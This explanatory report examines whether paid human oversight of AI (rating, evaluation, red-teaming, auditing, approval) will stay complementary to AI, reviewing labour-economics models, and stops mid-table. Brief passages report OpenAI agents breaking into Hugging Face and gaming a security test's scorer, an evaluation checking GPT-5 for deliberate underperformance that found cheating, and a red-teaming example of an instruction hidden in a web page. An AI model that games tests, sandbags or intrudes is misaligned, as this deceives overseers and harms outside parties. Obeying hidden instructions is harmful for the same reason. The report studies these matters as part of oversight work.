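# Will Human Evaluation and Oversight Work Stay Complementary to AI Development?

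## What oversight work is, and what it means for work to be a complement

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work of judging, testing, auditing and approving AI systems and their output. Developers of large AI models pay people to rate answers, measure what a new model can do and look for ways to make it misbehave. Companies that use the models pay people to approve the models' actions. This report calls all such paid human work oversight labour.

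AI now does a growing share of oversight work. Labour economists distinguish work that a new technology replaces from work that it makes more valuable, and many writers on AI put human checking in the second group. They argue that as machines produce more, someone will have to judge whether the output is any good. That seems right, but it leaves open whether people or AI will do the judging, and whether more valuable work means more jobs, better pay or neither.

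### The jobs

Raters do their work first, while the model is still in training. A rater might read two answers to the same question about a medicine and mark the better one, and the developer uses many such choices to train the model towards answers that people prefer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, lists what workers from outside data platforms do for the company: choosing between outputs, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

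A capability evaluator measures what a model can do, for example by giving it a set of known software flaws and counting how many it can turn into working attacks. Anthropic generally tests several snapshots, which are copies of a model saved during training, and bases its decision on the version it means to release and the trend leading up to it. The company ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house. Outside groups also evaluate models, such as METR, a non-profit research organisation that tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. By then, software was already doing part of the reading. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating.

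A red-teamer looks for failures by acting as an adversary would. For example, they might hide an instruction in a web page and see whether an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser) follows it. Much of this work happens before release, but some continues afterwards through rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

An outside auditor checks conduct against a standard and reports to someone other than the company. For example, Anthropic has committed in writing to test its models regularly for catastrophic risks and publish the results. An auditor could ask for the test records and tell a regulator whether Anthropic kept this commitment. In practice, the work of auditors and evaluators overlaps. When METR tested GPT-5, it also asked OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. In a system card for two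 later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic included METR's findings alongside its own assessment.

Incident investigators work out what happened after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, wrote in a summary with the same title that there were about 1,200 agents. Within four hours the agents had found a universal way to cheat on the security test they were taking, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats.

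The last role is the approver, who works wherever people use the finished model. When a coding agent is about to delete a folder on a company server, for example, the approver clicks yes or no.

The amount of work for raters and evaluators grows with the number of models and versions in development, while the amount for approvers grows with the number of actions that agents take. The number of actions can increase a thousandfold while the number of models stays the same.

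### Substitutes and complements

An input to production is a substitute for AI if firms use less of it when AI becomes cheaper or better. It is a complement if its value or use rises. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) gives the example of a labourer who is good with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator, and whose wages will generally fall as excavators spread. For a labourer who can drive one, the excavator is a complement.

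Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily one input replaces another. Suppose machine checking becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to human checking. If firms then use 5 percent more machine checking for each hour of human checking, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 20 percent more, it is 2. At zero, firms need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At infinity, the two are perfect substitutes and firms use only the cheaper one.

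The elasticity of substitution describes the ratio between the inputs, but it does not determine whether human hours rise or fall, because cheaper checking also makes the final product cheaper and customers may buy more of it. In the textbook case with two inputs and a fixed wage, cheaper machine checking raises human hours if the price elasticity of demand for the product is larger than the elasticity of substitution, and lowers them if it is smaller. Suppose machine checking is half of all costs, its price drops by 10 percent, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Human hours then rise by about 5 percent if the elasticity of demand is 1.5, and fall by about 1.5 percent if it is 0.2.

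### Tasks and jobs

Most current research on automation treats a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a technology takes over. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have done much to develop this approach. In *Automation*, a review of the literature, Restrepo (2023) describes two opposing effects. The displacement effect is that workers lose the tasks machines take over. The productivity effect is that those tasks now cost less, so output can grow, and demand for the tasks people still do can grow with it. Workers fare worst under technologies that displace many of them but save little money.

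Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, add a third effect, "reinstatement", in which innovation raises the demand for labour by creating new tasks in which people have an advantage. Oversight jobs fit this description rather well, since paid work attacking language models, for example, did not exist before the models did. But a task that starts out human stays human only as long as people do it better or more cheaply than a machine.

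Restrepo's model treats substitution at two levels, and the difference matters a lot for the claim about checkers. Within a single task, such as welding a seam, a machine and a worker are perfect substitutes. The amount done is the worker's hours times the worker's productivity, plus the machine's contribution, and the firm picks whichever is cheaper. Different tasks, however, can be complements. A car needs both welding and design, and one does not replace the other. When tasks are complements, making one cheaper shrinks its share of total cost and leaves a larger share for the rest.

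With AI, execution (producing a first version of something) and evaluation (judging whether it is correct and fit for use) are plausibly strong complements, since few customers want unchecked code or unchecked medical advice. Cheaper execution should then raise the demand for evaluation, but not necessarily for *human* evaluation, because a person and a program may be as interchangeable at evaluating as a person and a robot are at welding. The popular argument shows that the two tasks are complements, but it relies on an unstated assumption that people and machines are complements too.

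Autor writes that "tasks that cannot be substituted by automation are generally complemented by it." The claim covers only tasks that automation cannot take over, and the workers who do them still need not gain. If plenty of other people can supply the same skill, newcomers will hold pay down. In Autor's extreme case, American estate agents, so many people entered the trade when house prices rose that average earnings did not rise at all. Pay for rating simple answers looks vulnerable to the same influx, at least where the task needs no special training. Workers can also lose out if customers do not want much more of the product, because higher productivity then means fewer workers.

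### What happened to bank tellers

The cash machine is the best-known case of a machine that did not destroy the job it imitated. Autor describes it using research by the economist James Bessen. The United States had about 100,000 cash machines in 1995 and about 400,000 in 2010, yet over the thirty years to 2010 the number of bank tellers rose slightly, from 500,000 to around 550,000. The average branch employed over a third fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988. But branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The number in urban areas grew by over 40 percent, partly because of deregulation. Two thirds as many tellers per branch, multiplied by 1.4 times as many branches, gives 0.93 of the original number of tellers, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. Tellers also came to count less cash and sell more credit cards and loans.

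In *Tellers* (2012), the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 560,000 tellers and forecast 567,300 for 2020. The bureau expected online and mobile banking to reduce demand, but badly underestimated by how much. By 2025 there were only 339,200 teller jobs, 39 percent fewer than in the 2012 report, and the August 2026 edition of *Tellers* projects 294,500 for 2035. The number of bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since dropped by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank.

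Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, a commentary by the investment firm's chief economist, explains that the cash machine automated a task, while mobile banking automated the whole trip to the bank. The share of customers who used branches as their main way of banking fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025. A law passed in 2000 that gave electronic signatures the same force as ink ones also contributed. Schickling believes that AI is still in its cash-machine phase. That may be true of the labour market as a whole, but oversight work needs to be assessed separately. A tool that helps a reviewer read faster resembles the cash machine, whereas a system that passes outputs from one model to another and then to the customer, with no reviewer, resembles mobile banking.

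Autor, for one, warned in 2015 against taking the tellers as a typical case.

### The arithmetic of volume

Branches times tellers per branch gives tellers, and the same kind of sum works for checking. Let N be the number of outputs that need a check, h the hours that a person takes over each check, and m the share of checking that software can do at any volume without extra human time (the mechanical share). Human checking hours H are then

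H = N × h × (1 − m)

Suppose people do all the checking at first, and then AI produces ten times as many outputs. If software takes over 80 percent of the checking, the hours people spend on it double, because 10 × 0.2 = 2. If software takes over 95 percent, those hours halve, because 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

| Share of checking automated | Human hours if outputs grow tenfold | Growth in outputs that keeps hours constant |
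|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 times the old level | 5-fold |
| 90% | unchanged | 10-fold |
| 95% | half the old level | 20-fold |
| 99% | a tenth of the old level | 100-fold |

The last few percentage points of automation matter most. Going from 80 to 90 percent halves the human hours, as does going from 90 to 95, while going from 95 to 99 divides them by five.

*The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans, 2026) starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, then everyone does the other 10 percent. That can happen, but it keeps everyone busy at the old hours only if the amount of work grows tenfold. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, points out that lawyers who lose 90 percent of their tasks might instead have less legal work to do, and there would be fewer lawyers.

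The three quantities do not change independently. Software will probably take the easy checks first, so h is likely to rise. If the remaining 5 percent of checks each take three times as long as the average check used to, hours in the tenfold case go up by half instead of falling by half (10 × 0.05 × 3 = 1.5). People may also have to supervise the checking software, and those hours count against m. But firms have some control over N, because they can check a sample. Anthropic writes that for models that do not advance the frontier, it may leave out the most laborious studies, such as uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. More models therefore need not bring a proportional increase in slow, human-heavy testing.

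Anyone who predicts more work for human checkers because AI output is exploding has supplied one number out of three.

### Why pay and employment can part ways

Tellers' pay rose relative to other workers' between 2010 and 2025, even as two in five teller jobs disappeared. The median teller earned $24,100 in 2010, or 71 percent of the median for all US jobs, and $43,030 in 2025, or 84 percent. Other forces on low wages may account for much of that gain, but one theory also links it to the job losses.

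*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) begins by comparing accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both spent much of their time in 1980 on routine tasks that software later took over. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real pay rose from $13.07 an hour to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their average real pay fell from $14.30 an hour to $12.43.

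The explanation rests on the assumptions that a worker can do every task up to a certain level of difficulty and none above it, and that each worker must be able to do every task in the job that machines have not taken over. A worker therefore qualifies only if they can do the hardest remaining task. Computers took over simple bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with problems that require training, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did earned more. For inventory clerks, computers took over the tasks that had required some knowledge, such as checking stock against specifications, and left counting and shelving. Almost anyone could now do the job, so more people entered it and pay fell.

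Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They rated a task as more expert when its description used more rare, field-specific words, a measure that predicts wages. In jobs that came to require more expertise, pay tended to rise and employment to fall relative to other jobs, while the opposite tended to happen in jobs that came to require less. Separately from changes in expertise, employment shrank in jobs that lost tasks.

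Autor and Thompson mention that employment of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because each clerk now produced so much that firms had all the accounting they wanted. They exclude this possibility from their model by assuming that demand for each occupation's output responds strongly to price. That assumption is doubtful for oversight work, because a developer may want a given model tested only until the developer is confident enough to release it.

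The employment gain in jobs that come to require less expertise may not last either. In Autor and Thompson's model, employment jumps when a job loses its last expert task, then slowly shrinks as automation continues. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*, from August 2026, projects job losses in both trades by 2035. It projects 5.6 percent fewer bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks and 7.6 percent fewer shipping, receiving and inventory clerks, though the second category does not quite match Autor and Thompson's.

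Automating most of a checking job can raise or lower its pay, depending on which tasks are left. A red-teamer might spend four days a week on variations of known attacks and one day inventing new ones. If software takes over the variations, inventing attacks becomes the whole job, and the few people who can do it can ask for high pay. A reviewer of contracts drafted by AI might instead see software take over finding the legal errors, leaving only the names and dates to confirm. That job no longer needs a lawyer, and there may be more reviewers than before, on lower pay.

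Employers may also change which tasks belong to which job. Gans gives the example of a radiologist whose hospital brings in AI to read images. The hospital could ask the radiologist both to talk to other doctors and to supervise the model, or it could hire a specialist to supervise it. In the first arrangement, oversight takes time and skill, but a count of oversight jobs would leave it out because no one has it as a job title.

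### Four questions

The claim that human checking will stay complementary to AI can mean at least four things:

- Does human checking add anything? That is, does AI plus a human checker produce a better result than AI alone?
- Do organisations hire people to do it, and for how many hours?
- What do they pay?
- Do the people catch errors? Of the mistakes that reach them, how many do they find?

A yes to one of these questions is weak evidence for a yes to the next. Pay and employment can move differently, as they did for accounting clerks. Hiring doesn't always depend on whether the work adds something, either. A law may require a human signature, which keeps people employed even if the signature improves nothing. Or human checking may add a great deal by preventing harm to outsiders, but the developer has little reason to pay for it.

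In a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang, people who had the chance to check ChatGPT's writing added nothing measurable to it. The experiment, which Autor (2026) presents in the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and offered some of them, at random, the use of ChatGPT. A third of the people with access submitted its first draft unchanged. About half said they had edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text. Longer editing was not associated with higher grades, and people who used ChatGPT scored no better than its raw output. This is good evidence that having a person between the machine and the customer does not by itself improve the product, but it is thin evidence about professional checkers, because the tasks were short and nobody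 had asked the participants to act as inspectors.

On pay, Autor suggests asking whether anyone would miss us if we stayed at home. As long as only people can do a task that limits total output, they would be missed, and the value of their labour grows along with the economy. Once a machine can do the task, a person's work is worth only the computing cost it saves. People may still do the task, but what they can charge depends on the price of the machine, however important the task is.

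The question about errors overlaps with the question about adding something, but they are different questions. Suppose software finds 90 of the 100 errors in a batch of code. A reviewer who finds 60 errors, all of them among those 90, is competent but adds nothing. A second reviewer finds only 15, but eight of those are among the ten that the software missed. The second reviewer would score far lower on an ordinary test of skill, but reduces the number of errors that get through from ten to two.

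## Economic models in which better AI makes human checking more valuable

To make a decision, people need a forecast of what will happen and a judgment about how much each outcome matters. Machine learning has made many forecasts cheap to produce. If a forecast is of little use without judgment, this should make people who have that judgment more valuable. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, the University of Toronto economists who have done most to develop this idea, find that it holds for some kinds of judgment but not others.

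### Prediction and judgment

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) defines judgment as what people use to make decisions whose goals nobody can write as code. It shows that better prediction raises the return to one type of judgment and lowers it for another.

Agrawal and colleagues model a choice like a bank's decision on a loan application. Turning the application down is safe, while lending is risky and pays only if the borrower is reliable. Sometimes a machine can determine for certain whether the borrower is reliable. If it can, the bank lends in half of the cases. If it can't, the bank turns the application down. They then add a person to the model, who may notice something the machine missed, either a hidden opportunity that makes a good loan more profitable or a hidden cost that makes it less profitable.

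Suppose the machine can read 20 out of 100 applicants. The bank lends to 10 of them and rejects everyone else, including the 80 it cannot read. A loan officer who is good at finding hidden opportunities could change the decision in any of those 80 cases, while an officer who is good at finding hidden costs has only 10 loans to stop. If the machine improves and can read 80 applicants, the bank lends to 40 and only 20 remain unread. The officer who finds opportunities could then change the decision in only 20 cases, while the officer who finds costs has 40 loans to stop.

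People who check AI output mostly look for hidden costs, so this result favours them. When an AI agent acts by default more often, there are more occasions when someone can usefully stop it. But Agrawal and colleagues also show that people will leave some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb later distinguish cases where automating the prediction helps a person decide from cases where it also automates the decision. The person keeps a role as long as nobody can code what they look for. If a model can learn to spot hidden costs from examples, the bank no longer needs the second officer either.

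### When a better tool rewards better judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, extend the argument to thinking tools in general, from design software to generative AI. In their model, a worker improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round the worker has to spot something worth improving, put effort into improving it, and then recognise whether the result is any good and make use of it. They call the ability to spot a possible improvement "opportunity judgment" and the ability to get value out of a successful one "payoff judgment". For a writer, payoff judgment includes reading a draft and recognising whether it works.

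A better tool always makes opportunity judgment more valuable. In the simplest version of the model, a worker who spots a new improvement with probability γ in each round makes γ/(1 − γ) improvements on average before running out of ideas. A worker with a γ of 0.5 averages one improvement, and a worker with a γ of 0.8 averages four. If a tool adds $100 to the net benefit of every improvement, the first worker gains $100 on average and the second gains $400.

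Payoff judgment becomes more valuable only under a condition. The net benefit of a round is

M = p × α × Δ − cost of effort

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, α is the chance that the worker recognises and uses a success, and Δ is what a success is worth. A small improvement in α is therefore worth p × Δ, and a tool raises that value only if it raises p. It may not, because people put in less effort when they have a better tool. Suppose a success is worth $1,000 and the worker succeeds 60 percent of the time. Raising α by 0.1 is then worth about $60. If the tool lifts the success rate to 80 percent, the same improvement in judgment is worth about $80. If the worker relaxes so much that the rate drops to 55 percent, it is worth about $55. With one set of equations that Agrawal and colleagues use, the two effects cancel exactly.

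In their example of a physician, AI makes judgment more valuable. The physician puts less effort into diagnosis with an AI tool, but the diagnoses become more accurate, so knowing how to treat each disease is useful more often. The condition also seems to hold in Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT experiment. According to Autor's slides, people with access spent 40 percent less time on the task, and the quality of their work rose by 18 percent.

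Raters and approvers use payoff judgment when they decide whether a finished piece of work is good enough. A red-teamer who thinks of a new line of attack uses opportunity judgment. In the model, the guarantee that better AI makes human work more valuable is therefore firmer for the inventive red-teamer than for the rater or approver.

There is little direct evidence on this distinction. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Roldán-Monés gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters made their arguments clearer, while stronger debaters improved in areas such as credibility and refutation. Perhaps the tool replaced skill at stating points clearly and amplified judgment about which points to make. But this is only one possible interpretation of a single experiment, and the scoring categories were designed for judging debates.

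The model's main assumption is that judgment belongs to the worker. A better tool changes the chance of success and the cost of effort, but not α or γ. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgment. They still expect full automation to become less attractive as tools improve, because someone would have to specify the judgment in advance. Older software did require this, but an AI model trained on thousands of human ratings learns much of the raters' judgment without anyone specifying it.

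### O-ring automation

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) proposes a model that gives checkers a different kind of protection. The name comes from a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, which was named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this kind of production, the qualities of the tasks multiply. Ten steps at quality 0.9 give a product of quality 0.35, and a single step at zero reduces the whole product's quality to zero.

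The article *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, sets out the mathematics. A worker divides h hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. If machines take over k of the tasks at quality θ, output changes from

(ah/n)ⁿ to θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a worker has eight hours for two tasks, writing and checking. Each hour spent on a task adds 0.1 to its quality, and output is the product of the two qualities. Four hours on each task gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If a machine takes over the writing at a quality of 0.3, the worker can spend all eight hours checking and reach 0.8, so output is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Output rises by half even though the machine writes worse than the worker did, because the worker can concentrate on one task. Gans and Goldfarb call this mechanism "focus", and it explains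 why income from work can rise when machines take over part of a job. It also means that firms cannot decide what to automate task by task, since automating one task changes the return to automating the next.

The focus effect is probably weaker for checking than it is in the formula. In the formula, the eighth hour adds as much as the first, but someone who has read a short contract three times will find little new on the fourth reading.

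The same multiplication shows how good a machine checker must be before it replaces a human one. Suppose AI builds something at quality 0.6, a person checks it at quality 1, and the output is worth 10 times the two qualities multiplied together. The person costs 1, so the firm is left with 10 × 0.6 × 1 − 1 = 5. A machine checker of quality c that costs almost nothing would leave the firm with 6c, so the firm replaces the person only if c is above 0.83. If AI builds at quality 0.9 instead, the firm gets 8 with the person and 9c with the machine, and the threshold rises to 0.89.

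| Quality of AI building | Firm's return with a human checker | Quality at which a machine checker takes over | Most the firm would pay the person if the machine checks at 0.8 | Most it would pay if the machine checks at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0.89 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

A better builder makes the checker harder to replace and lets the checker charge more. But even with a perfect builder, a machine needs a quality of only 0.90 to replace the person, so it can take over while it is still clearly worse at checking. The machine has to be better when the output is worth more. If the output is worth 100 times the product of the qualities, the machine needs 0.98 in the first row and 0.99 in the other two. The threshold is lower when the person makes mistakes. A person who checks at 0.9 loses the job to a machine at 0.73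 in the first row and 0.79 in the second.

All of this assumes that only the builder improves, but in practice the same advances tend to improve the machine checker too. If the builder goes from 0.6 to 0.9 and the machine checker from 0.8 to 0.95, the most the firm would pay the person falls from 1.2 to 0.45.

The assumption that qualities multiply is also questionable. If a checker's job is to catch the builder's mistakes, a better builder leaves fewer to catch. A perfect checker prevents 40 errors per 100 outputs when the builder gets 60 right, but only 10 when the builder gets 90 right. Each check is then worth a quarter as much, unless the remaining errors are more serious. The O-ring model suits checks without which the product is worthless, such as an approval the customer insists on. Counting prevented errors is a better model of proofreading, where better AI makes each check less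 valuable.

The number of tasks in a job also matters. In an example from the article in Imas's newsletter, a firm has to spend $10 million to automate a task. If it is the last human task in the job, the firm saves the whole salary, but if 19 others remain, the firm still needs the worker. An engineer who reviews code among a dozen other duties is therefore safer than someone whose only task is approving work. A reader of the article concluded that "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." Gans writes, more mildly, that wages are harder to predict once full automation becomes credible, because the worker contributes more while the firm's alternative to the worker also gets better.

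AI may also replace human checkers who are better at the job than it is. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model work as a sequence of steps, where AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain. They find that a firm can gain by giving AI a step that people do better, if that allows the chain to continue. The data fit this, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. A human check in the middle of an automated process therefore looks vulnerable, while a check at the very end may last longer because it doesn't interrupt the chain.

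### Bottlenecks across the economy

Dario Amodei's remark about the last 10 percent of a job is a bottleneck argument. According to Fortune (2026), he has also cited Amdahl's law, the computer science principle that a system's slowest component limits its speed.

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have put a number on such limits, which Autor presents in his slides. Suppose that tasks making up a share s of all costs become free and unlimited, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, which is below 1. Output then grows by a factor of

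(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise total output by only about 2 percent, because everything else would still be scarce.

If execution is 90 percent of a product's cost and checking is 10 percent, the formula with σ again at 0.5 implies that free execution raises output tenfold but no further, because checking then limits it. Checking also becomes the only remaining cost. In the version of the argument most favourable to checkers, Jones and Tonetti's scenario where some tasks permanently require people, labour's share of income approaches 100 percent.

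This depends on the word "permanently". Jones and Tonetti also model a scenario in which machines can do every task, growth explodes, and people are no longer the bottleneck. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) adds another condition, that workers benefit only if AI vastly outperforms people. Otherwise AI is the kind of technology Restrepo warns about, which displaces many workers but saves little money.

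### The cost of verifying

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the economy around human checking. They expect AI to take over much of the judgment that Agrawal and colleagues leave to people, but they think time for verification will stay scarce. A manager who can recognise good work from one AI agent does not have time to check the work of a hundred agents running at once.

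Their model compares two costs for every task. The cost to automate it is

complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

so doubling computing power halves the cost. The cost to verify it is

expert's pay × time until the truth comes out / expert's experience

A compiler catches an error in milliseconds, but it takes years to learn whether an investment in a start-up was sound. Catalini and colleagues count this whole wait towards the cost of verification, even if the expert reads for only an hour, because whoever approves the work is responsible for it in the meantime. If an expert earns $800 a day, the result takes ten days to become known and the expert has 4 units of experience, verification costs $800 × 10 / 4 = $2,000. A firm with $2,500 to spend on verification will go ahead. If the checker has half the experience and the same pay, verification costs $4,000 and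 the firm will not go ahead.

More experienced checkers usually earn more, and their pay can rise faster than their speed. If hourly pay is proportional to experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with four times the experience earns eight times as much. That expert finishes the check in a quarter of the time, but the check still costs twice as much.

A firm automates a task if AI does it for less than the human wage, and verifies the result if doing so costs less than the checking budget. These two conditions divide work into four zones.

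| Zone | Is AI cheaper than a person? | Can the firm afford to verify? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | AI does the work and people verify it |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | AI does the work without adequate verification |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | People do work that others can verify |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | People do work whose quality is hard to establish |

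Mathematical proofs belong in the safe zone, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Auditing every line of a huge AI-written code base would be possible but too expensive, which puts it in the runaway zone. As computing gets cheaper, work moves out of the two human zones. The cost of verifying the work, which falls slowly if at all, determines whether it ends up in the safe zone or the runaway zone.

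Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably. This gap can understate the risk. If AI can affordably do half of all tasks and people can affordably verify half, the gap is zero. But if only 20 percent of tasks are in both halves, then 30 percent are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues recognise this and say that these tasks drive the risk.

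#### Why firms would skip the check

A firm may have sound financial reasons to deploy unverified output. Suppose a flawed release has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 million of damage, and a $30,000 check would prevent it. The expected damage is $100,000, so the check is worth its cost. But if the firm would pay for only a fifth of the damage, its own expected loss is $20,000, and it saves money by skipping the check.

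One firm's checking also produces tools and safety knowledge that its competitors can use, so each firm has a reason to let the others pay for it. And if customers cannot tell careful suppliers from careless ones, the careless ones can charge less and drive the careful ones out of the market.

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep hiring expert checkers where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in health care, finance and defence. Even there, checkers would review only samples, because the volume of AI work grows with computing power and the number of expert hours does not. Elsewhere in their model, human checking still adds value, but organisations often don't hire people to do it.

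#### Why human checking would be unstable

Catalini and colleagues give two reasons why the supply of good human checkers might shrink. The first is loss of skill, because AI takes over the junior work in which people used to gain experience. The second is what they call the "codifier's curse". Every time an expert corrects an AI system, the correction can become training data, which makes that expert a little less necessary. Experts as a group would do better to withhold their knowledge, but few know something that no one else does, so if one refuses the work, another will take it. This second argument fits rating work well, since developers buy ratings to train models on them, but it fits auditing less well because an auditor's report need not become training data.

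Firms could respond by having AI check AI, which gets cheaper as computing does. Catalini and colleagues consider this falsely reassuring because the two systems may share blind spots. Suppose one AI gets 10 percent of its outputs wrong and a second AI catches 90 percent of these errors. Undetected errors then make up only 1 percent of all outputs. But if half of the errors come from a blind spot that both systems share, the second AI misses all of those and still catches 90 percent of the rest. Undetected errors then make up 5.5 percent of outputs, although the firm's records would still show that every output had passed a check.

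The mechanism is real, but Catalini and colleagues simply assume that it is large. Whenever AI does the checking, they multiply the rate at which AI drifts from human intentions by a penalty "much greater than one". They apply no such penalty to human checkers, who also share blind spots with each other and with models trained on human writing.

#### How much the model can show

Catalini and colleagues do not calibrate their model to data. The wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power are inputs, and the graphs are illustrative. The model can therefore show how a verification shortage might arise, but not when one would arrive or how bad it would be.

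Its central conclusion also owes a lot to how it is set up. Human verification and verified machine work combine in a formula with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1:

effective labour = (human verification)^(1 − α) × (verified machine work)^α

Without human verification, effective labour is zero. If α is 0.5 and verified machine work grows a hundredfold, effective labour grows tenfold, and so does the contribution of each extra hour of human verification. In this formula, people are complements to AI by assumption.

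Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as execution once it becomes measurable, as when programmers replace a manual review with an automatic test. Human verification is therefore, by definition, whatever machines cannot yet check, so automating a check does not count against the result. The remaining work may well become more valuable per hour, but the model does not give its size, the oversight residual, which anyone thinking of becoming a checker needs to know.

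Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, was harsher in his newsletter, *Import AI 447*. He enjoyed the paper's ideas but wondered whether it was "theory slop", because the economic theory seemed mostly for show and parts of the text read as if AI had written them. Catalini and colleagues do thank four AI models for "scalable execution". Still, the argument about firms that do not pay for the damage they cause is standard economics and does not depend on the rest of the model.

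### A forecast that people will mostly control AI

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar prediction without a formal model. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they forecast that a growing share of what people do at work will consist of controlling AI. Narayanan has since predicted, in slides for a World Bank conference, that most tasks will be about specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

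Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is an analogy with the Industrial Revolution, which automated much physical labour, after which many workers moved on to operating and supervising machines. They expect AI to bring a similar, near-total redefinition of work, but slowly. Narayanan compares AI to the internet, which took decades to reshape office work, wiped out some professions and helped people in most others. They also argue that firms have a commercial reason to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

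That last claim contradicts Catalini and colleagues, who expect firms to profit from skipping checks. Each view is probably right about different products. If an AI booking system sends customers to the wrong city, the company hears about it the same day and pays for the mistake. But when AI-written code has a security flaw that surfaces three years later in someone else's network, the company may never pay for it.

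The most direct objection is to the historical analogy. When machines took over physical work, people could turn to mental work. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what people will turn to when machines take over mental work as well. Controlling AI is mental work, so the analogy supports the forecast only if AI remains worse at it than people are. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to treating AI as a mere tool and to inferring that a technology must be normal because its effects arrive gradually. It also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor exclude from their claim "superintelligent" AI, a concept they consider incoherent in its usual form. But an AI system does not need to be superintelligent to check another system's work better than a person can.

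Even if the forecast about control's share of work is right, that share can rise without people spending more time on control. Suppose a team works 100 hours a week and spends 10 of them controlling AI. If AI takes over 80 of the other 90 hours, control goes from a tenth of the team's work to half, but the team still spends 10 hours a week on it.

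## Economic models in which automated checking replaces the human checker

Checking an AI system's work involves many separate tasks. A lawyer reviewing an AI-drafted contract compares it with a template, looks up the cases it cites, searches for unusual clauses and decides whether the client should sign. Software can take over these tasks one at a time, just as it took over bookkeeping tasks from accounting clerks. A model that protects human checkers has to assume that this process stops somewhere. Catalini, Hui and Wu put the assumption into their definition of human verification. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives it a symbol of its own, so one can change its value and see what happens. (Li Gan works at Texas A&M University and is not the Joshua Gans of O-ring automation.)

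### The oversight residual

Gan divides every job into execution and evaluation. The human labour that goes into one unit of the job's output is

H = e × s + (1 − e) × r

where e is the share of the job's tasks that consist of execution, s is the human labour that each execution task still takes, and r is the oversight residual, the share of evaluation work that stays human however capable AI becomes. Better AI lowers s but leaves r alone.

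If a job is 80 percent evaluation (e = 0.2) and the residual is 0.5, human labour before AI takes over any execution is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. If AI halves human execution, labour falls only to 0.50. But if AI also gets better at evaluation and the residual falls to 0.1, labour falls to 0.18.

| Scenario | Human execution (s) | Residual (r) | Human labour per unit of output | Growth in output that keeps hours constant |
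|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | none |
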